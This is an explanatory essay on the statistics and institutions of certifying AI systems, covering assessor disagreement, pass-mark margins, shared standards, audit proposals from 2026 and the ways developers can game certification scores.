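The assessors in the White House study also shared their evidence, a set of public documents that the team compiled for each company and indicator before scoring. Their 75.6% therefore leaves out the disagreement that would arise if each assessor had to find the evidence. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as one that requires companies to work on "protecting children". Meta got credit for partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The team's rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, but another team could reasonably have chosen the opposite rule.

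Assessors can also agree on a scoring rule that changes the result. The White House study gave full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images to companies that make no models of that kind. Suppose one of these companies has 13 of the 30 points, including all four for labelling. It scores 43%, but would score 35% (9 of 26) if the assessors left out the indicators that don't apply to it. Two assessors who follow the same rule would agree on either figure, so no agreement statistic would reveal the problem. For a related reason, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, which they fear would "set in stone an imperfect measure".

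### Errors that spread across indicators

An assessor's overall impression of a developer can affect every score they give it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Berg and colleagues found that when a rating agency gave a company a high score in one category, it was more likely to give that company high scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the company and category being scored. One CVSS user also admitted choosing an implausible value for a metric to force the score down to "low".

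*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports what may be the same effect in AI. A panel at a global bank watched vendors demonstrate ten platforms for building AI agents and scored each platform on nine capabilities, such as memory and the use of tools. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores for the nine capabilities rise and fall together, was 0.98. Ali and colleagues argue that scores for such different capabilities should not be so closely related, and that the panel was partly scoring the quality of the presentations.

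That is plausible, but some vendors may build better platforms in every respect. The panellists' individual scores could have helped to separate these explanations. If a panellist who gave a platform an unusually high score for memory also gave it unusually high scores for everything else, that would suggest a halo effect. The bank had not kept the individual scores, so Ali and colleagues could not check for this or calculate agreement between panellists. Cronbach's alpha measures agreement between items, not between people, so it cannot replace that calculation.

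Halo effects make a total less reliable than it appears. If the errors on the invented standard's four indicators each have a standard deviation of 8 points and are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard error of 8 / √4 = 4. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 6.3, and if they are identical, it is 8. Ali and colleagues suggest separate scoring sessions or specialist sub-panels for different capabilities, and would require specific evidence for each score. A certifier could have one person score testing and another score incident response, with neither seeing the other's results.

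### Verdicts near the pass mark

Suppose the invented standard has a standard error of 4, which is smaller than the rough estimate for a single assessor in the White House study. A system's true score is the average it would get over many independent assessments. That average can still be biased, as it was for C and D, which averaged 66 and 74 although both were really at 70. If errors are normally distributed, a system with a true score of 71 has a 60% chance of passing the threshold of 70.

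If A and B both have a true score of 71 and separate assessors score them, the chance that exactly one passes is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48%. Both pass 36% of the time, and both fail 16% of the time. Two assessors who independently score one system this close to the pass mark would also disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as if each had tossed a coin.

As with the newcomers' systems earlier, a certifier can protect the hospital by setting the cut-off above the bar. Engineers who inspect manufactured parts call the extra margin a guard band. To hold the chance of a false pass to 5% for a system exactly at the bar, the certifier needs a cut-off of 70 + 1.645 × 4 = 76.6. The cost falls on systems that are good enough but not far above the bar:

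| True score | Chance of passing at 70 | Chance that two assessments disagree | Chance of passing at 76.6 | Chance that two assessments disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 11% | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 71 | 60% | 48% | 8% | 15% |
| 75 | 89% | 19% | 34% | 45% |
| 80 | 99% | 1% | 80% | 32% |

With the guard band, a system with a true score of 71 fails 92% of the time instead of 40%. One with a true score of 75 fails 66% of the time instead of 11%, and even at 80 a fifth of assessments fail. A developer that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true score of about 83. Assessors still reach inconsistent verdicts, but now on systems with scores around 76.6.

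Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. False failures do less harm than false passes if a bad system could injure patients and the hospital has other certified systems to choose from, but they may not if the alternative is an older, more dangerous system or none at all. The share of certified systems that fall short of the bar also depends on how good the applicants are, so it is not the same as the 5%.

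More assessments reduce both kinds of mistake. Averaging four independent assessments halves the standard error to 2 and lowers the cut-off to 73.3, so a system with a true score of 75 passes 80% of the time. But verdicts very close to the bar would still be unreliable. With the cut-off back at 70, a system with a true score of 71 would need 44 assessments to have a 95% chance of passing. It makes more sense to pass systems that score above 76.6, fail those below 63.4, and reassess those in between.

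The certifier should then average the repeated results instead of accepting the best one. Otherwise, a system exactly at the bar would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent assessments, even with the guard band. Averaging does not remove any error that the assessors share, such as counting test reports without checking the tests.

All of this assumes that the certifier knows its standard error, which it can estimate only by having several assessors score the same systems separately. Accreditation bodies in some fields require such comparison trials.

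### Two systems above the bar, or two equal systems

Certificates for A and B support the claim that both systems reach the bar, but not that they are equally well controlled. Scores of 80 and 95 both clear 76.6, yet the systems are probably unequal. With a standard error of 4 points on each independent score, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, well below the 15-point gap. Conversely, scores of 60 and 61 are almost equal, but neither system passes.

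To show that two systems are equivalent, statisticians use an equivalence test. The certifier first chooses the largest difference that would not matter to the hospital, say 5 points, and then has to show that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. Testing for a difference and failing to find one does not show that the systems are equal. Careless assessments make that result more likely, because larger errors make real differences harder to detect.

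With one assessment of each system, that interval extends 1.645 × 5.7 = 9.3 points on either side of the observed difference, so two identical scores of 71 would not establish that A and B are within 5 points of each other. With four assessments of each, it extends 4.7 points on either side, and the two averages would have to be within about a third of a point of each other to establish this. The hospital needs to show only that both systems meet the bar, and scores of 80 and 95 are enough for that.

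Bias affects the two claims differently. If one assessor scores both systems and always gives 5 points too many, the extra points cancel when the hospital compares the systems, but they make both systems more likely to pass. With a cut-off of 76.6, two systems that deserve 70 would each pass 34% of the time instead of 5%. Using the same assessor for both systems therefore makes a comparison fairer without making either certificate more trustworthy. If a generous assessor scores one system and a strict assessor scores the other, both claims become less reliable.

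### A panel with confidential grades

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies on expert judgement much more than the White House study does. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, although not every reviewer graded every domain. They used no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

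This design lets experts weigh facts that a yes-or-no indicator would miss. For instance, according to the index, Meta's whistleblowing policy gets reasonable scores for quality, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Confidentiality may also help reviewers be frank about companies that could fund or employ them. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the panel, so another panel could grade the same companies and compare the averages.

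Outsiders cannot check how far the seven reviewers agreed. They cannot calculate an ICC or a standard error, look for halo effects, or see whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score. If two reviewers disagreed about a company's governance, outsiders cannot tell whether they read the evidence differently or gave weight to different indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between the reviewers' discretion and consistency across the panel. It also cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the reviewers could all agree on a score that rests on false information.

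The missing standard error matters because several companies are close to a grade boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28 overall and a C+ requires 2.3. Even if all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising three or four of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have kept it at C+. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a passing D− by 0.05.

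The panel also gained a member since the previous edition, and the index gained two indicators. OpenAI's lower grade could therefore reflect worse conduct, a different panel, different indicators or ordinary disagreement among reviewers. The institute could publish the individual grades without names. If seven well-known reviewers would be too easy to identify, it could instead publish the spread of grades in each domain. Either would help outsiders judge whether a drop from C+ to C is larger than the reviewers' usual disagreement.

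## What does a shared standard fix, and what does it leave open?

The AI Safety Index lets each reviewer decide how much an indicator matters. A standard can settle such questions before anyone starts scoring, so that assessors who never meet apply the same rules. To make separate assessments comparable, its writers have to fix at least seven things:

| What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
| --- | --- |
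| System boundary | One assessor tests the model alone, and another tests it with its filters and tools |
| Version | The certificate describes the March release, but the hospital runs the September one |
| Conditions of use | A passes with a nurse checking every answer, and B passes with nobody checking |
| Indicator definitions | One assessor counts 60 hours to contain an incident, and another counts 40 |
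| Test methods | Outside experts write the attacks on A, and B's developer writes the attacks on B |
| Evidence rules | One assessor accepts a written policy, and another wants logs showing that staff followed it |
| Pass mark | One certifier requires an average of 70, and another requires 70 on every indicator |

Assessors can easily define the system they are assessing too narrowly. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that screened new customers in a trial run at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault was in the agent's configuration, so an assessor who tested only the language model would probably have missed it.

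Tuan and Sanyal also compared several ways of writing test scenarios for the same 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios generated from a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, while scenarios built around typical users covered 33.1%. The first method did not clearly beat simply asking a language model for scenarios. Suppose one assessor uses the rule-based scenarios and another uses the user-based ones on an agent that breaks three requirements, and their tests catch every breach they cover. If coverage of each requirement is independent, the first assessor has an 86% chance of catching at least one breach (1 − 0.517³), and the second has a 70% chance.

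Assessors also need comparable amounts of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If another evaluator had a month with a rival's model, the two reports would be based on very different searches for problems.

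When a standard specifies more details, its certificates are easier to compare, but each one applies to fewer situations. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost within a minute of launch in 1996 because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked on the older rocket, but Ariane 5's faster trajectory produced a number too large for it to handle. Similarly, a certificate for an assistant that answers doctors' questions in English is poor evidence about the same assistant answering patients in Spanish.

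### Certifying a process, a result or an argument

Standards also differ in what an assessor must judge. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 provides requirements for AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, assesses its own risks, and selects controls, justifying any on the standard's list that it leaves out. The auditor then checks that the management system meets the requirements and that staff follow it, but the standard sets no limit on how often a model may give a dangerous answer.

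The developers of A and B could therefore both hold this certificate with different scopes, controls and risk tolerances. International rules for certifiers of management systems forbid clients to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms. An auditor could still establish that B's developer has an incident response procedure and rehearses it, but would have no reason to check for containment within 48 hours unless the developer had set itself that target.

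A performance standard specifies a result, such as refusing at least 95% of the dangerous requests in a set test. Developers can reach the result however they like, so a certifier can apply the standard to systems with different designs. But the standard covers only the tested behaviour, and the test stops being informative once nearly every model passes, as happened with three of the four refusal benchmarks in the HarmBench audit.

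A safety case is a structured argument that one system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that an assistant will not cause serious medication errors in a hospital. It divides that claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and gives the argument to a reviewer who looks for gaps. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

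The method suits AI because a developer can address the dangers of its own design, but this freedom makes systems harder to compare. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several types of argument that an AI developer might use. One is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and another is that outside controls would prevent it from doing so. System A's developer might use the first argument and system B's developer the second. A reviewer could reasonably accept both without learning whether one system is safer than the other.

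A certifier can recover some comparability by requiring every developer to support the same main claim while letting each choose its own argument. Suppose every developer has to show that its assistant causes fewer than one serious medication error per 100,000 uses. If a test finds no errors in n independent uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so a developer that relied on testing alone would need about 300,000 error-free uses. Another developer could combine a smaller test with evidence that pharmacists catch most errors. The reviewer would still have to judge whether both arguments support the claim equally well.

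Reviewers also have to be willing to reject a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

### The same assurance level for different claims

Buyers of security products have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the security functions it provides and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level therefore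 means more confidence in the vendor's claims, even if those claims are modest.

Windows 2000 earned level 4 in 2002. The security requirements for that evaluation assumed a well-managed, non-hostile group of users. Another product could earn the same level for claims about resisting strangers on the internet, and a buyer who compared only the levels would miss the difference.

A protection profile reduces this problem. It is a common set of threats, assumptions and security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and a government or a group of users and vendors usually writes it. Products that conform to the same profile must meet the same core requirements. In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates agreed to limit recognition largely to evaluations against jointly developed profiles and evaluations at the two lowest levels. The United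 States goes further and accepts only products that conform to an approved profile.

Tuan and Sanyal's proposed certificate for AI agents would benefit from a similar arrangement. It rates a specific version of an agent as approved, conditional or rejected within an "operational envelope", which lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties it must preserve, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. The pass threshold rises with autonomy, so it is lower for an agent that only makes suggestions than for one that acts alone. That makes sense, but a hospital that sees "approved" on two agents cannot tell whether they passed the same tests.

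A shared profile for medication assistants could set the same envelope, tests and floors for every developer. The hospital would still have to check that the profile fits its situation. Profiles also take time to write, and established firms may shape them to suit existing products, so a new kind of agent might have no suitable profile for years.

### Keeping assessors aligned

Even a detailed standard needs people to apply it. Before an accreditation body accredits a certifier, its experts watch the certifier carry out some assessments. National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, which helps a certificate from one country gain acceptance in another. These checks can exclude incompetent or biased certifiers, but two competent assessors may still score B's monitoring differently.

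Reference cases address this more directly. A reference case is a system, or a file of evidence about one, for which experts have agreed on a score and written down their reasons. Assessors can practise on it, and the certifier can include it in their normal work without telling them. Exam boards in England do this with answers that senior examiners have already marked.

In a comparison trial, several assessors score the same system without conferring. Organisers often convert each result to a z-score:

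z = (assessor's score − agreed score) / σ

Here σ is the spread that the organisers consider acceptable. If the agreed score is 70 and σ is 3, an assessor who gives 73 has a z-score of 1 and one who gives 79 has a z-score of 3. By convention, a z-score more than 2 away from zero is a warning, and one 3 or more away requires action.

A trial can also separate an assessor's own inconsistency from differences between assessors if each assessor scores the system twice, some months apart. Suppose each assessor's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the assessors' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3.2. A single assessment by a randomly chosen assessor then has a standard error of √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4, as in the invented standard. If training with reference cases halved the standard deviation between assessors to 1.6, the standard error would fall to 2.9. The cut-off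 that limits false passes to 5% at the bar would fall from 76.6 to 74.7, so fewer good systems would fail.

A reference case with planted faults can also reveal errors that all the assessors share, because the organisers know what the assessors should find. Tuan and Sanyal used 25 planted faults to evaluate their test scenarios, and a certifier could evaluate its staff the same way.

AI assessment has little of this machinery so far. NPR reports that the field consists of a few dozen organisations working without uniform rules. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate it from inside the company. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. An accreditation body would have to decide whether that conflict disqualifies Accenture or whether it is enough to separate the evaluation team from the team promoting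 the tools. In Eswatini, the national standards authority is exploring AI certification, but allAfrica reports that this depends on validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation.

### Banks with common rules and the same portfolio

Banking offers a more direct test of whether a shared standard makes independently built systems comparable. Under international rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, large banks may build and use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need against losses. The rules fix some features of the models, and national supervisors must approve each one.

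In *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Market Risk* (2013), the committee reported giving 15 banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Because the positions were identical, the difference could not reflect different risks. Part of it came from supervisors, who had set different multipliers for different banks, and the rest came from the banks' modelling choices, such as how much historical data to use. All the models had met the same standard for measuring trading risk, which required them to estimate the ten-day loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time.

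In a second exercise the same year, the committee asked 32 banking groups to estimate the risk of lending to borrowers that many of them had in common. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. These differences could move an outlying bank's reported capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%. Most banks stayed within one percentage point of the benchmark.

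In the same way, two AI developers could agree that A controls risk better than B and still disagree about whether either reaches 70. The committee suggested that the banks might have disagreed partly because they had too little data, since the borrowers in the exercise seldom defaulted. AI developers also have too little data on rare, severe incidents.

The comparison is imperfect because the banks assessed their own portfolios and benefited from lower capital requirements, while a third-party AI certifier should have no such interest. It fits best where a certifier accepts a developer's own risk estimates. The certifier could send the same invented system to each developer's risk team and compare the results before relying on their estimates for real systems.

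Regulators responded by limiting the effect of the models. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that the risk-weighted assets a bank reports using its own models could not fall below 72.5% of the total from standard formulas. If the formulas give €100 million, the bank has to use at least €72.5 million. This narrows the range, but the models can still produce different estimates, and the limit can penalise a bank whose portfolio really is unusually safe. European supervisors also repeat the benchmarking every year, which helps them identify banks with outlying estimates.

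### AI audits in late 2026

The main arrangements for auditing advanced AI fix much less than the Basel rules do. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with more than 30 other researchers, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning reliable enough to support agreements between countries.

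Like those in Common Criteria, these levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide. A high level does not show that a system is safe, because a Level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that the system is dangerous. The levels would still help a buyer see that a favourable report on A from a Level 1 audit is weaker evidence than a favourable report on B from a Level 3 audit.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed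 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

"As intended" refers to what each company intends. The Accord calls for an outside assessment but sets no pass mark, so if one signatory plans to stop 99% of attempts at misuse and another plans to stop 80%, both could satisfy their auditors. The Accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

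Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, adds that the Accord does not define who may assess a developer or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap.

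*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Developers design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The paper reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 does not require an independent audit or set a common pass mark, and developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Verification under this approach can show whether a developer follows its published practices, but those practices may differ widely between developers.

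Proposals for an industry standards body come closer to a common bar. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That would require a pass mark, but the proposal leaves the body to set it.

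OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is expected to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how developers should fulfil earlier safety promises, and create qualifications for auditors (Li, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with an AI Safety Organisation*, 2026). Li's article is in Chinese and draws on reporting by The Information.

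The organisers had not settled whether the authority would run tests itself. It would set benchmarks to decide which models need an evaluation, which is different from setting a passing mark. Li also reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round. Buyers would then have no common basis for comparing those developers' models with the rest.

Governments outside the United States are also moving towards independent testing. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for independent evaluation of advanced models, although Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no thresholds for which companies or models the law would cover. That month, six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call, a declaration that includes some independent testing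 and a promise to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that enforcement is unclear.

| Arrangement | Outside assessment | Common pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposed, at four levels of confidence | None |
| White House Accord | Promised by six companies | None |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | None |
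| Hassabis's proposal | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Planned, with no value yet |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, with details undecided | None announced |
| Australia's planned law | Required | None announced |
| Paris call | Some testing promised | None |

Until somebody writes a common bar, a certificate under any of these arrangements could at most support a claim that an assessment took place or that a developer followed its own rules. A common bar would also need consequences for failing to meet it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing also needs measurement standards and an obligation to fix whatever the testers find.

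### When an update ends a certificate

A certificate describes the system the assessor examined. If A's developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or gives it a new tool, the old score is only indirect evidence about the changed system. A supplier's update to the underlying model can have the same effect, even if A's developer does nothing.

Reassessing every change would be slow and expensive, so the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates the difficulty of applying this definition with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains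 it on new data for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians no longer consider it the same system. The provider has also licensed the system to other hospitals, whose copies may now differ.

Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its set of requirements for working properly and its overall level of trustworthiness. Auditors can check these conditions, but the overall level is itself a composite index, so a system could become less accurate and more transparent, keep the same total, and count as unchanged. The test also needs a tolerance for scoring error.

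The same question arises when comparing two systems at the same point in time. Ferrario describes two border-control systems from one vendor that use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one responds faster. Whether evidence about one applies to the other depends on whether speed is a requirement. He argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for this and largely leaves the matter to sector-specific standards.

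A certifier can make updates easier to manage by agreeing in advance on permitted changes, such as monthly retraining on the same kind of data followed by a fixed set of tests. It should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 1-point drop each time, five updates could lower A's score from 71 to 66 without triggering a reassessment.

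Regular retesting is another option. Avani Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional security examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and retests the agents every quarter. That is much better than a single test at launch. But a developer that releases a new version every week would release about 13 a quarter, so the certifier would also need a rule for the versions between tests.

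### Two certified systems used together

Suppose the hospital buys A and B after each has passed, and connects them. A reads letters from family doctors and fills in patients' records, and B uses the records to suggest drugs. When A cannot read the part of a letter about allergies, it leaves the allergy field blank, and B treats a blank field as "no allergies". Each system may have behaved correctly in its own tests, but together they could recommend a drug that kills a patient.

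Engineers handle this by stating what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A's guarantee would be that it leaves unreadable fields blank, and B's assumption would be that a blank field means the patient has no allergies. Anyone comparing the two statements would see the mismatch. Scores of 71 and 71 don't include this information, so a standard for systems that work together should require these statements alongside the scores.

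Some failures appear only when systems react to each other repeatedly. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a book about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268, so a $100 book would pass $1 million after 39 rounds. Slightly undercutting a competitor and charging a premium over one are both ordinary pricing rules, so testing either program alone might not have revealed a problem.

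Using one system as a backup for another does not solve the problem either. If A and B each miss 1% of dangerous prescriptions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one 0.01% of the time, but if they make the same mistakes, the figure is still 1%. Separate development does not guarantee independent mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. AI systems from different companies may also share an underlying model or training data, which makes them more likely to fail on the same cases.

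The hospital therefore has to assess the combination as a separate system, with its own boundary and conditions of use. Whether it can depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that share rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A hospital that runs both agents can test them together and switch either one off. If one belongs to an insurer, the two organisations need to agree on who tests the pair and who can stop it. On the open internet, the hospital may not know which agent its own will interact with.

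## What happens when developers optimise for the score?

Once buyers rely on a certificate, developers have a reason to raise their scores. Many will do this by improving their systems, as the standard's authors hope. Others may turn to gaming, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in the construct. A simple model adds gaming to the score:

observed score = true standing + gain from gaming

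Two more invented systems, G and H, both score 71. G's true standing on risk control is 71, so its developer has gained nothing from gaming. H's true standing is 59, and its developer gained the other 12 points by coaching staff for the assessor's interviews and tuning the system to published test questions. If the pass mark and the bar are both 70, both systems get the certificate but only G meets the bar. Averaging more assessments reduces chance error, but it would not expose H, because every assessor would meet the same coached staff.

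### Unequal gaming and higher stakes

If gaming raised every developer's score by 12 points, it would do little harm, because the certifier could raise the pass mark from 70 to 82 and the same systems would pass as before. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, derives this from a model in which people can distort several features that feed into a score. When everyone is equally good at distorting a feature, whoever uses the data can subtract the distortion, but when abilities differ, the user cannot tell a good candidate who distorts little from a worse one who distorts a lot. G and H would both fail at a pass mark of 82, so G's developer would lose its certificate because it had not gamed the score.

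Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, use the term "natural action" for what somebody would do without any incentive to impress, and "gaming ability" for how easily they can do more than that. A high score can come from either. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

To see why, suppose developers' true standings have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to their gaming ability. At low stakes, developers gain 6 points on average from gaming, with a standard deviation of 4, and each developer's gain grows in proportion to the stakes. If there is no other error, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true standing falls quickly:

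| Stakes | Average gain | Standard deviation of gains | Share of variance from true standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 86% |
| Twice as high | 12 | 8 | 61% |
| Three times as high | 18 | 12 | 41% |

In the last row, differences between scores depend more on gaming than on risk control. This is because gaming raises some scores more than others. The certifier could correct for the average gain by subtracting it.

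Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Suppose hospitals already use a certificate, and insurers start offering discounts to developers who hold it. Developers now have more to gain from a high score, so the hospitals may learn less from the same certificate.

Higher stakes do not always make scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on standardised testing, examined a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same test either for school accountability or to compete for places at top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for it. But the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at college.

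The theory and the Brazilian evidence are compatible, because preparation can be useful in itself or more common among people who would do well anyway. An AI developer that writes an incident plan only because an assessor will ask for one still has a plan when something goes wrong, but training a model on leaked test questions brings no comparable benefit. When choosing indicators, a certifier should therefore identify the easiest way to raise each one and ask whether a hospital would benefit if developers took it.

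### Giving gameable evidence less weight

One response is to rely less on evidence that developers can manipulate. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a decision-maker estimates each candidate's quality from data that candidates can inflate. If she ignores the inflation, she raises her estimate by 1 point for every extra point in the data. Candidates respond by inflating their data, she trusts the data less, and in the paper's illustration they settle where she raises her estimate by about 0.7 points per extra point. Frankel and Kartik prove that she would make more accurate decisions by committing to a lower figure, such as 0.6, because candidates would have less reason to inflate their data.

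The commitment is hard to keep because once candidates game less, the data become more trustworthy and would justify a figure of about 0.75, which tempts her to break her promise. The gain can also be modest. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality and quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, her typical error in the illustration falls only from about 5.5 points to 5.2. Slides by Frankel and Kartik (2020) on the same model show that the gain can be far larger for other values.

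Ball extends the idea to a score with several parts. The best scoring rule gives some features less weight than their statistical value justifies, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, to keep the score right on average. A feature loses more weight when people differ more in their ability to distort it. If some developers are much better than others at writing impressive monitoring reports, the invented standard should give those reports less weight, even if monitoring matters as much as testing.

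In Ball's model, the decision-maker does better with this score than with all the separate features, because seeing them would tempt him to reweight them, which would encourage distortion. This is an argument against publishing a profile alongside the total. But the model has one decision-maker with one aim, whereas buyers of AI systems have different needs, so the information lost by hiding the profile probably matters more to them.

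A pass mark also creates incentives that these linear models leave out. The reward depends only on reaching 70, so a developer at 59 has a strong reason to gain 11 more points, while one at 30 or 90 has almost no reason to raise their score. Gaming will therefore be most common just below the pass mark, where the hospital most needs an accurate score. A certifier can look for an unusual cluster of scores just above 70, although honest developers who improve until they pass would produce a similar cluster.

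### Work that nobody scores

Developers can also weaken their risk control while earning every point honestly. In the classic analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In the main version of their model, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given to all the tasks. A higher reward for one task then draws attention away from the others.

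Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. Pupils would still get better at those basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also illustrate the distortions of testing with a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. That is gaming in the sense used here, because it raises scores without improving anyone's skills.

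The same diversion could happen at an AI developer. Suppose six of its ten safety engineers run the tests that the standard scores, and the other four investigate strange failures that hospitals report, which is work the standard doesn't score. When the certificate becomes valuable, the developer moves three of the four to testing. Its tests really do improve, so an auditor looking for deception would find none, but only one engineer is left to investigate the failures.

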